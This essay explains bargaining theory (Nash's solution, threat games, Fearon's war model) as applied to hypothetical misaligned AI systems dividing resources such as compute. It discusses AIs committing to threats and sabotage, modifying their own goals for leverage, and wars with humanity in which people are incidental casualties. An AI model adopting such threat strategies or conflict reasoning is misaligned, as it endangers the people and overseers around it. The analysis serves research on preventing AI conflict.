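# Disagreement points and threat strategies in bargaining between misaligned AI systems

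## The fallback outcome in a bargain between two AI systems

When two parties bargain, each compares the proposed deal with what it would get if the talks failed. Economists call the pair of payoffs the parties would get in that case the disagreement point, or fallback. A party with a poor fallback cannot hold out for much, so each side has a reason to improve its own fallback and worsen the other's.

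Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have different goals and can agree on how to divide a resource both could use, such as a large block of computing capacity. Each may be working faithfully for a different company, or each may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators did not intend. Bargaining theory applies equally to both cases because it requires only that A and B want different things and that some deal would leave both better off than no deal.

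Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research agenda on cases like this for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI. Economists and political scientists had already studied conflict between people and between states. Clifton treats AI systems separately because they may be better than people at making credible commitments, may be able to modify themselves or build successors, and may be able to model one another closely. A system that can show its code to a rival might prove that it will carry out a threat, whereas a human negotiator can only insist. But Clifton also notes that AI systems lack the visible anger by which people signal that they mean a threat, and worries that a better theory of commitment could make threats more effective instead of rarer. Clifton presents all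 this as conjecture about future systems.

In a later agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes one way such a bargain can fail. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in their demands before either has seen the other's. The demands add up to 120 per cent, so no deal is possible and both systems get the fallback. The fallback can therefore be the actual outcome of a bargain as well as a source of leverage.

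### Payoffs and what the parties can reach together

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a party by that party's own goals. If the outcome is uncertain, the payoff is the average of the possible outcomes' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Each party's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperature scales do, so a payoff of 5 for A can't be compared with a payoff of 5 for B without a further assumption.

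The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that A and B could reach together. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise between agents too far apart to communicate, includes pairs that the parties can reach by choosing their actions at random with agreed probabilities. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither party can gain without the other losing. Treutlein also requires that the fallback lie inside the feasible set and that some feasible pair be better than the fallback for every party, since otherwise the parties have nothing to bargain about.

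Transferable utility, the assumption that the parties can pay each other in a currency both value equally, greatly simplifies the arithmetic. The frontier is then a straight line, and all that matters is how large the total is and how the parties divide it. This is a strong assumption for AI systems with unrelated goals, because a unit of computing capacity might be worth a lot to a system with an urgent project and almost nothing to one that already has enough.

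### The Nash bargaining solution

The feasible set and the fallback do not yet determine a deal, because many points on the frontier beat the fallback for both sides. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one. He assumed two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill, each fully informed of the other's preferences, and asked what a reasonable solution would have to look like. He imposed these conditions:

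- The parties never settle on an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both.
- If some options disappear but the agreed outcome is still available, the parties still agree on it.
- If the situation is symmetric between them, they get equal payoffs.

The answer must also not depend on the arbitrary units of either party's payoff scale. Write d₁ and d₂ for the fallback payoffs of A and B, and x₁ and x₂ for their payoffs under a deal. Nash showed that only one rule meets all the conditions. Among the feasible deals that leave neither party below its fallback, choose the one that maximises

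(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because mixing such a pair with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. If the parties could reach every point in the square, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. The actual feasible set is part of that square and contains (1, 1), so by the second condition (1, 1) is still the solution.

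In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are not comparable, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. With a common currency, the gains can be compared, and the rule gives both parties the same profit over the fallback.

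Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and if they fail to agree, A falls back to 20 and B to 10. The fallbacks total 30, so a deal creates 70 more units than failure would. Each system gets half of those 70 units on top of its fallback, which gives A 55 and B 45. The product of their gains is 35 × 35 = 1,225, compared with 30 × 40 = 1,200 if they split the 100 units evenly.

If B's fallback drops from 10 to 0, the gain from a deal rises to 80. Each party gets 40 of it, so the result is (60, 40). A gains 5 units, even though its own fallback and the total to be divided are unchanged.

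For any total T, A's share is (T + d₁ − d₂)/2. Only the difference between the two fallbacks matters, and A gains half of any increase in d₁ − d₂. A should even be willing to damage its own fallback if B's falls further, and neither party suffers the damage if they reach a deal. With a fallback of (15, 0), for instance, A gets 57.5, more than the original 55.

Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, but negotiators can reach it without multiplying anything. Suppose the parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries some chance that the talks collapse for good. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, a result that Treutlein credits to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky. In this model, the fallback is what the parties get if the talks break down by accident.

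### Commitments, threats, warnings and offers

A could lower B's fallback, as in the step from (20, 10) to (20, 0), by committing to harm B if the talks fail.

A commitment is a step that binds an agent to a later action it might not want to take. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a buyer who makes one final offer and arranges to pay an extreme penalty if he amends it. The seller can then only take the price or lose the sale. Schelling counts many manoeuvres as commitments, including removing one's own option to back down and handing the final decision to someone who would want to follow through. An AI system might do either by building a successor with fixed instructions.

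A threat is a conditional commitment to harm the other party, at some cost or no benefit to oneself, unless it concedes. In Schelling's account, the threatener announces that it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. Someone who threatens to blow up the room if you don't close the window will fail unless he has somehow left himself no choice but to do it. If he has, and you still refuse, both of you lose. Clifton therefore counts carrying out threats, like war, as a form of waste.

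A warning sounds like a threat, but it doesn't commit the speaker to doing anything they wouldn't otherwise want to do. In Schelling's example, a landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to do that anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. Similarly, A might warn B that without a deal it will take any unclaimed computing capacity, because it has a use for it. This gives B true and useful information about the fallback. If A says it will erase B's stored work, even though doing so would leave A worse off, it is making a threat.

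Offers can be hard to distinguish from threats. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for judging what counts as worse or better. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes it a threat, but Kiener reports that later philosophers disputed this.

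Two AI systems that have never met have no normal course of events to use as a baseline, and they may not share a morality to use instead. Treutlein, citing Stuart Armstrong, observes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome one treats as the default. The parties therefore cannot determine the fallback by distinguishing threats from offers, because they need a default to make that distinction.

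A party can use a threat to demand a particular thing, as a robber does, or to move the fallback so that the usual bargain starts from a point that favors it. Schelling noticed that Nash's later work on threats concerns the second use. With a common currency, moving the fallback helps A only if the threatened act would hurt B more than A. Schelling argued that a threat attached to a particular demand needs no such comparison. It succeeds if the target believes it and would rather comply than suffer the harm.

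### Which outcome is the fallback?

In his 1950 paper Nash could take the fallback as given. He restricted himself to cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If Bill and Jack fail to agree, they go home with their own goods. Parties that can hurt each other have no such obvious resting place, and theorists have proposed several candidates:

- *No interaction.* Each party gets what it would have if the two simply left each other alone.
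- *An equilibrium.* Each party does what is best for itself, given what the other does.
- *The most each can guarantee itself.* Each party gets the best payoff it can secure however badly the other behaves; Treutlein suggests a milder version that leaves out purely spiteful behaviour.
- *Committed threats.* Each party first binds itself to what it will do if the talks fail, with an eye to the bargain that will follow, as in the model Nash published in 1953.

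Where failure would mean open conflict, the fallback is whatever each side expects to get from fighting.

A small example shows how much depends on the choice. A and B each have a project, and each can either build its own or sabotage the other's. The table gives the payoffs, with A's first.

| | B builds | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | (6, 4) | (0, 2) |
| **A sabotages** | (5, −3) | (−2, −4) |

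Each system does worse by sabotaging than by building, whatever the other does. If B builds, A gets 6 by building and 5 by sabotaging; if B sabotages, A gets 0 by building and −2 by sabotaging. B gets 4 by building and 2 by sabotaging when A builds, and −3 by building and −4 by sabotaging when A sabotages. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's own payoff by 1 or 2 units and the victim's by 6 or 7. If each system chose independently, both would build, which also gives the largest total payoff, 10 units, compared with 2 when only one sabotages and −6 when both do.

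The two can also make side payments in a currency both value equally. Since they cannot improve on a total of 10, bargaining has only one thing to decide here, which is who pays whom to refrain from sabotage. Nash's rule gives a different answer for each fallback:

| Fallback | Reason for using it | Division (A, B) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | Both do what is best for themselves | (6, 4) | None |
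| (0, −3) | Each gets only what it can guarantee itself | (6.5, 3.5) | B pays 0.5 |
| (5, −3) | Only A has committed itself to sabotage | (9, 1) | B pays 3 |
| (0, 2) | Only B has committed itself to sabotage | (4, 6) | A pays 2 |

A's share runs from 4 to 9, although in every row both systems build and nobody sabotages anything.

The third row is troubling because B gives up three of its four units to stop A from doing something A doesn't want to do. If A really has committed itself, B gets −3 by refusing, so giving in seems sensible. But Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, finds fallbacks of this kind suspicious, because a party would choose to minimise the other's payoff only if it expected the other to give in. If A had known that B would never give in, it would have had no reason to commit itself. This raises the question of whether the power to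 sabotage should affect the division at all.

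## What each side expects from open conflict

In the sabotage example, A and B knew exactly what each would get if the talks failed. If failure means open conflict, they can't know this, because either side might win. Political scientists handle the problem by treating war as a lottery in which both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. Each side's fallback is then its average winnings minus its losses from fighting.

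### War as a costly lottery

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard version of this model for two states. If they fight, A wins the whole stake with some probability p and B wins it otherwise, and each suffers losses from fighting whatever the result. A's fallback is p times the stake minus A's losses from fighting, and B's is (1 − p) times the stake minus B's losses from fighting.

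Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of computing capacity, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would use up 10 units for A and 15 for B. From a fight, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 units and B expects 40 − 15 = 25. These fallbacks total 75, so a deal saves the 25 units that a fight would use up. Nash's rule splits this saving evenly, giving A 62.5 units and B 37.5.

Neither system would accept less than its fallback, so A's share in any deal must lie between 50 and 75. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' losses from conflict. Some models put the deal in the middle of the range. In Fearon's, A makes the only offer and takes the most B would accept rather than fight, which here would be 75. If B made the only offer instead, A would get 50.

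With an even split, A's share is

pT + (c₂ − c₁)/2,

where T is the stake and c₁ and c₂ are the costs to A and B. A gets what it would expect to win, adjusted by half the difference in costs. If fighting costs both sides the same, the deal simply follows the odds of victory. Each side can improve its odds by spending on weapons beforehand, but by the time the talks start that money is gone.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what each side could gain. A state with little use for a disputed territory therefore has high costs in his sense, even if the war would hardly damage it.

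### How destruction changes the split

War can also destroy part of the stake. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) assumes that it destroys a fixed fraction, so the winner gets only what is left. *Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006) makes the same assumption and works out the deal under Nash's rule. The sides divide what would survive a war according to their chances of winning, and they split equally what the war would destroy.

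If a war would destroy 40 of the 100 units and cause no other losses, A expects 0.6 × 60 = 36 and B expects 24. A deal saves those 40 units, and each side gets 20 of them. The table compares this with other kinds of damage, keeping A's chance of winning at 0.6.

| Effect of a fight | Fallback (A, B) | Deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | (60, 40) | (60, 40) |
| Destroys 40% of the stake | (36, 24) | (56, 44) |
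| Destroys the whole stake | (0, 0) | (50, 50) |
| Costs B 40 units of its other assets | (60, 0) | (80, 20) |
| Costs A 40 units of its other assets | (20, 40) | (40, 60) |

Damage to the stake hurts the likely winner most, because the likely winner expected to get the most from it. In the second row, A's fallback drops by 24 and B's by 16. The weaker system therefore gets a better deal the more of the stake a war would destroy. If the same 40 units of damage fall on one side alone, that side loses 20 units in the deal, whatever its chance of winning.

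Destruction also widens the bargaining range. In the second row, both sides prefer any share for A between 36 and 76 to war, and Skaperdas suggests that nuclear war has been avoided so far partly because it would be so destructive. But a wider range gives the sides more to argue about, and war destroys more if they fail to agree.

### Why a deal can still fail

Fearon proved that there is a deal both sides prefer to war if fighting harms both of them, they agree on the odds of winning, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the stake finely. To explain a war, we therefore have to show what kept the two sides from finding such a deal, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

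Mutual optimism may explain why the two sides fight. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B thinks its own chance is 0.6. As before, A would lose 10 units by fighting and B would lose 15, whoever wins. A therefore won't accept less than 70 − 10 = 60, and B won't accept less than 60 − 15 = 45. Together they require 105 units, but only 100 are available. Their estimates add up to 1.3, and the excess of 0.3 is worth 30 units, which is more than the 25 they would lose by fighting. They could still have agreed if the excess had been 0.2, which is worth 20 units.

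Fearon does not think optimism is a full explanation. Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and revealing the truth may weaken the party that reveals it. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese assurances about the quality of Japan's army, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it. An AI system that had found a flaw in its rival's defences would face the same difficulty, since the rival would repair any flaw it learned about.

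The two sides can also agree on the odds and still fight because one doesn't know the other's costs. Suppose A makes a single final demand and knows only that fighting would cost B either 5 or 35, with equal probability. B would accept a demand for 65 whatever its costs, but would accept a demand for 95 only if they were high. The larger demand gives A 95 half the time and a war worth 50 the other half. That averages 72.5, which is more than 65, so A does better by risking war. B can't prevent this by saying its costs are low, because it would say so in either case. A low-cost B needs a signal that a high-cost B wouldn't send, such as mobilising its forces, but Fearon notes that such signals carry a real risk of war themselves.

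*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that if uncertainty causes wars, predicting or explaining a particular war is like predicting or explaining the result of a coin toss.

Better information doesn't always make conflict less likely. Powell notes that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. He puts more weight on commitment problems, in which both sides can see a deal better than fighting, but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

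A shift in power can lead to war if the side gaining strength can't commit to a future division. Suppose the disputed capacity yields 100 units a year, a war would permanently destroy 10 per cent of it, and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.75. If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 90 = 36 units a year. If it waits, A will be able to get 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves B at most 32.5. A would promise B 40 units a year to keep the peace, but once A is stronger it has no reason to keep that promise. Even if A hands over all of the first year's yield, a patient B does better by attacking now.

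Under Powell's condition for very patient parties, war follows if the rise in A's chance, multiplied by the fraction of the stake that survives, exceeds the fraction destroyed. Here 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, which is more than 0.1, so war follows. If war destroyed 40 per cent of the stake, no rise from 0.6 would be large enough to cause it. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. A might therefore avoid the war by giving up some of its new strength.

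An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 if B attacked first, A needs 65 units to refrain and B needs 40, which again adds up to 105. Both would prefer an enforceable peace, but without enforcement neither can trust the other not to attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war on their own. He thinks they more often narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make the other obstacles harder to overcome.

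Fearon also considered stakes that the sides can't divide, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to other issues. Powell argues that this too is a commitment problem. The sides could draw lots for the stake, with a 0.6 chance for A, and expect 60 and 40 instead of 50 and 25, but the loser of the draw could still go to war. Clifton adapts the lottery idea, suggesting that two countries could run a war simulator they both trust and give the territory to whichever side wins the simulation.

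Talks also fail if both sides have committed to demands that add up to more than the stake, as with the two AIs that each locked in 60 per cent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that independently built systems could end up in this position just by having different standards of fairness. In the case where war destroys 40 per cent, A might refuse anything below 60 units, to match its odds of victory, while B insists on the 44 it gets under Nash's rule. They would then fight over 4 units and end up with 36 and 24 on average. Greater intelligence might not solve this, because any shared standard would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the standard too.

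### What might be different about AI systems

The model's inputs are the chance of winning, what each side would lose by fighting, and the value of each share of the stake. Several writers have argued, without measurements, that future AI systems would change these inputs.

The value of a share depends on the system's goals. A system that wants as much of something as possible might value its hundredth unit of capacity as highly as its first, so its payoff is linear in resources. A system with a limited task might be nearly satisfied by a small share. Skaperdas doesn't discuss AI, but his analysis of diminishing returns applies to this difference. Suppose fighting over 100 units uses up no resources, and A's payoff is proportional to the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the stake is worth half as much to it as the whole. A 0.6 chance of winning everything is then worth the same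 to A as a guaranteed 36 units. If B's payoff is linear, B needs 40 units to match its expected payoff from fighting. That leaves room for a deal even though fighting wastes nothing. Nash's rule gives A about 48 units, compared with 60 if A's payoff were linear too, so being easily satisfied makes A easier to reach a deal with but reduces its share.

A system may instead gain little until it has nearly everything, perhaps because its project needs 80 units to work at all. If both systems are like this and war would destroy little, Skaperdas's analysis implies that they would rather fight than divide the stake in proportion to their odds of winning. Powell's lottery would be better for both than fighting, if they could commit to it.

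Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is the closest worked application of Fearon's model to AI. It considers conflict between AI systems and humanity, and only some of the reasons it gives carry over to conflict between two AI systems. It is also limited to AI systems with roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting and would have little reason to bargain.

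Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, the weapons may be new, and developers can't easily read a trained system's plans. He adds that many people may assume AI systems will always be docile and so put humanity's chance of victory at 1. The lack of a track record applies equally to A and B, but human overconfidence matters only if people make decisions for them. If A and B can inspect each other's code, they might also judge each other's strength better than people can.

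A and B might still disagree if they had the same data. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a system's priors, its beliefs before it sees any evidence about its opponent, could depend on accidents such as the random numbers used to start its training. No rule of rationality identifies one set of priors as correct. If the systems' priors did differ by accident, mutual optimism could arise without the private information that Fearon thought it required.

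Fast growth matters because it can shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. All three would shift power from humanity toward AI systems. Between A and B, only relative growth matters, so improving at the same pace creates no problem, but a sudden jump by one of them might.

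Goldstein also notes that some concessions would themselves shift power, such as allowing an AI system to improve itself or requiring it to accept an off-switch. Computing capacity could be another example, because a system that receives more of it may be stronger in the next round. In Fearon's analysis of strategic territory, however, such shifts lead to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change the odds of winning. This may be less of a danger with computing capacity, since A and B could transfer it in small amounts.

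How much each side loses in a fight depends on whether both can keep it limited. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 of the stake if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. He argues that in past wars both sides recognised boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians, and each expected the other to respect them. AI systems may have no civilians or territory comparable to humanity's. Two AI systems would at least resemble each other, so they might find limits that AI systems and people could not.

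Some outcomes could be worse for a party than losing everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that bargaining failures between AI systems could lead to human extinction or worse, and suggests that in the Cuban Missile Crisis both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender to nuclear war. If the threat of such an outcome lowers both sides' fallbacks by the same amount, the split stays the same. If it lowers only one side's fallback, the split can change greatly. In the original example, if B's fallback drops from 25 to −20, the deal moves from (62.5, 37.5) to (85, 15), and if it drops to −50, B gives up the entire stake.

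These inputs may not be fixed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a general AI might change its own goals to bargain, threaten or resist threats more effectively. If B made itself care less about war damage, so that a fight reduced its payoff by 5 instead of 15, it would gain 5 units in the deal. The change would help only if A could observe it, so Miller and colleagues assume that others can see at least part of such a system's goals.

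### A fallback that nobody observes

If A and B always reach agreement, they never find out what a fight would have given them. A reader commenting on Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* raises this as a problem for anyone who wants the fallback to match what would actually happen in a conflict.

Someone who sees A and B settle on (62.5, 37.5), and knows that they split the saving evenly, can infer that A's fallback was 25 units higher than B's, but not what either fallback was. The pair could have been (50, 25), (30, 5) or (0, −25). War would have wasted 25 units in the first case and 125 in the last. A peaceful record is therefore little guide to how bad a failure would be, and it gives neither system a chance to correct a mistaken estimate of its own strength.

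The commenter suggests assuming that bargaining sometimes fails and basing the fallback on what happens when it does. This would provide real data, but from a biased sample. Talks are more likely to fail if one side has overrated its chances or if fighting would do little damage, so the fights that occur may be milder than the ones that deals prevented.

Simulations and war games are another source of information about how a conflict would go, and Goldstein recommends war games for conflicts involving AI. Like Clifton's simulator, they rely on each side to report its own strength, which it has the same reasons to misrepresent as it had in the talks. Strength is harder to fake in real fighting. Skaperdas cites a model in which opponents fight a little at first to learn how strong the other is, but this causes some of the losses that the deal was supposed to prevent.

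### How third parties change the payoffs

The analysis so far has considered only A and B, but a fight would also affect other AI systems, companies, governments and the public, and they could affect it.

A third party can enforce a deal. Fearon compares states tempted to strike first to two gunslingers who both prefer to live in peace but need a sheriff to make it safe. In the first-strike example, A and B together required 105 units to refrain from attacking. If people could reliably impose a loss of 10 units on whichever system attacked, for instance by cutting its power supply, the requirements would fall to 55 and 30, and a stable deal would become possible.

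A third party can also take sides. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on how power might be spread among advanced AI systems, suggests that people could keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. If human support for B would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, the fallback changes from (50, 25) to (30, 45) and the deal from (62.5, 37.5) to (42.5, 57.5). B gains 20 units without a fight, and people could ask for something in return. But Fearon includes third parties' intentions in the private information that states hold. If A and B each privately expect human help, their estimates of their own chances of winning may again add up to more than 1.

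Onlookers can make conflict more attractive even if they never intervene. Fearon argues that a state may choose a damaging war over a concession that would make it look weak to others, and that a small nation may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue. If fighting would gain A and B 15 units each in later bargains with other systems, their fallbacks rise to 65 and 40, and no deal on this stake alone can satisfy both.

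Conflict may also harm people incidentally. *The Polarity Problem* describes humanity as a possible civilian casualty of long wars between AI systems, and Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside cities. This harm affects A's or B's calculation only if that system cares about it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton distinguishes conflict that harms the AI systems from conflict that harms people, since a war could be terrible for people but do the systems little harm.

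If only one system cares about harm to people, its concern weakens its bargaining position. Suppose B counts the expected harm as a loss of 20 units and A ignores it. B's fallback drops from 25 to 5, and its share of the deal falls from 37.5 to 27.5.

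## Nash's model, in which every enforceable threat counts

A and B can also choose what they would do if the talks failed. Each can commit to the action that gets it the best deal, even if another action would serve it better in a conflict. Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory to this case in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. In his model, a threat of harm affects the division whenever the party making it can commit to carrying it out, even if doing so would hurt that party too.

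The case for counting such threats starts with the sabotage example. Once A alone has committed itself, B gets −3 if it refuses every deal, even if it thinks A was wrong to commit. Nash's 1950 rule uses the payoffs that follow a failure, regardless of how they came about. The 1953 model also doesn't need to distinguish threats from offers, because it treats everything a party could do after a failure as a possible fallback and lets the parties choose.

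### How the model works

The model has four steps:

1. A and B each choose what to do if the talks fail. The choice can be a lottery, such as sabotaging with probability one half.
2. Each learns the other's choice, and neither can change its own any more.
3. Both state, at the same moment, the payoff they demand.
4. If some feasible deal meets both demands, each party gets what it asked for. If none does, both carry out their threats.

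The first two steps fix the disagreement point. The last two are then meant to lead to the Nash bargaining solution, but they seem at first to allow almost any split. In the earlier example, with 100 units and fallbacks of 20 and 10, suppose A demands 60 and B demands 40. Neither gains by changing its demand, because asking for more would make the talks fail and asking for less would get it less. The same is true if each demands 50.

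The game theorist Eric van Damme explains how Nash resolved this in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar. Nash supposed that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so demands adding up to a little over 100 still have some chance of success. Asking for one more unit then raises a party's gain but also the risk of losing all of it. At 60 and 40, A stands to gain 40 over its fallback and B stands to gain 30. An extra unit is worth a fortieth of A's gain and a thirtieth of B's, while the added risk is the same for both, so B has more reason to ask for more. Their incentives are equal only when their gains are equal, at 55 and 45. As the uncertainty approaches zero, the demands converge on the deal with the largest product of gains.

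### Why the threats lead to a single result

The parties' deal lies on the Pareto frontier whatever threats they choose, and on that frontier more for A means less for B. A and B therefore have exactly opposite preferences about which threats to make, even though both want a deal. Game theorists call such a game strictly competitive.

As Abreu and Pearce (2007) recount in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Nash showed that the threat game always has an equilibrium, a pair of threats from which neither party gains by switching. It may have several, but they all give the same payoffs. Suppose one equilibrium gave A 60 and another gave A 55. If A made its threat from the first and B made its threat from the second, A would get at least 60, because B can't gain by switching away from the first equilibrium. But A would also get at most 55, which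 is a contradiction, because A can't gain by switching away from the second.

This argument works only with two parties. With a third system C, a threat by A against B might help or hurt C, so the parties' interests are no longer simply opposed. Treutlein notes that the result may then not be unique.

Not every harmful act makes a useful threat. John Harsanyi drew a test from Nash's theory, which he repeats in Kuhn and colleagues. A party's cost of conflict is what it would lose if the fallback replaced the deal. A threat strengthens A only if it would raise B's cost of conflict by a larger proportion than A's own. With a common currency, the test is whether the threat would hurt B more than A.

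### The formula with side payments

With side payments, A's share is again (S + d₁ − d₂)/2, where S is the largest total payoff A and B can reach together, and d₁ and d₂ are their respective fallback payoffs. The threats don't affect S, so A chooses its threat to maximize d₁ − d₂ and B chooses its threat to minimize it.

They are therefore playing a zero-sum game in which the payoff to A is "A's payoff minus B's". By von Neumann's minmax theorem, such a game has a value v. A has a threat that keeps the difference at v or above whatever B does, and B has one that keeps it at v or below. The result is

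A gets (S + v)/2 and B gets (S − v)/2.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, credit this short form to Lloyd Shapley.

In the sabotage example S is 10. Subtracting B's payoff from A's in each cell gives the zero-sum game:

| | B builds | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 2 | −2 |
| **A sabotages** | 8 | 2 |

A wants a high number and B wants a low one. Each does better by threatening sabotage, whatever the other threatens, even though each does worse in the original game by actually sabotaging. If both can make the threat, v is 2. Removing the sabotage option from one or both systems gives the other cases.

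| Who can sabotage | v | Fallback (A, B) | Division (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Only A | 8 | (5, −3) | (9, 1) |
| Only B | −2 | (0, 2) | (4, 6) |
| Both | 2 | (−2, −4) | (6, 4) |

In the last row, the two threats offset each other, and the division is the same as if neither system could sabotage anything. The exact match is a coincidence. If mutual sabotage left A with −1 instead of −2, v would be 3 and A would get 6.5.

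But the threats make a breakdown much worse. Without sabotage, A and B get 6 and 4 even if they never negotiate. With both threats in place, a breakdown leaves them with −2 and −4, which is 16 units less in total. Neither gains by dropping its threat alone, since A's share would fall from 6 to 4 if only A did so, and B's would fall from 4 to 1 if only B did.

A threat in this model can also be a plain refusal to help. In an example from *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010), one party can give up 1 dollar to earn the other 101. If it does nothing, both get 0. Here v is 0 and S is 100, so each ends with 50, and the second party pays the first 51 dollars for its help. The formula treats this payment the same as the 3 units B pays A to refrain from sabotage.

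An advantage in threats can be hard to spot. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give this example:

| | B left | B right |
|---|---|---|
| **A top** | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| **A bottom** | (−2, −1) | (1, 2) |

If A commits itself to the top row, it will end up exactly 1 unit ahead of B whatever B does. So v is 1, and Nash's division of the largest total, 3, is (2, 1). The division is uneven even though the game looks symmetric, in that swapping the parties leaves the set of reachable payoffs unchanged and each party can guarantee itself an average of 0 by randomising.

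### How the cost of a threat affects the division

Since only the difference between the fallbacks matters, a threat is worth less the more it would cost the party making it. Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 paper illustrates this with a game in which A can wipe out both payoffs:

| | B left | B right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | (1, 5) | (2, 4) |
| **A destroys** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If each party did what was best for itself, they would get (1, 5). By threatening destruction, A can raise the difference between its payoff and B's from −4 to 0, so the division becomes (3, 3). If destroying left A with −1 instead of 0 when B plays left, the value v would drop to −1 and the division would move to (2.5, 3.5). If it left A with −4, the threat would gain A nothing and the division would return to (1, 5).

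The fallback based on what each party can guarantee itself doesn't change with this loss. A can guarantee itself 1 by keeping, while B can guarantee itself only 0, so bargaining from it gives (3.5, 2.5) in both versions of the game. Kohlberg and Neyman object that this approach treats A as if it could protect itself with one action and hurt B with a different one at the same time.

The guaranteed fallback of (0, −3) in the sabotage example has the same flaw, because no pair of actions gives both payoffs together. A gets 0 when it builds and B sabotages, and B gets −3 when it builds and A sabotages. Nash's model requires each party to choose one plan and accept any loss that plan would cause it. This is a reason to prefer the model to other rules that take hostile behaviour into account.

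### A bargain without side payments

The model also works when the parties can't pay each other, but then there is no simple formula. Treutlein gives an example, shown here with descriptive names for the actions. A chooses the row and gets the first payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B harms A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| **A defects** | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

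The first two columns form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The only equilibrium is (3, 3). With that as the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4), where each party gains 1.

The third column gives B a threat. If A defects, harming A leaves B with 2 instead of 3 and A with −3 instead of 3. Relative to the deal at (4, 4), the threat would raise A's cost of conflict from 1 to 7 and B's only from 1 to 2, so it easily passes Harsanyi's test. A has no threat that would improve its own position, so its best plan if bargaining breaks down is still to defect, and the fallback becomes (−3, 2).

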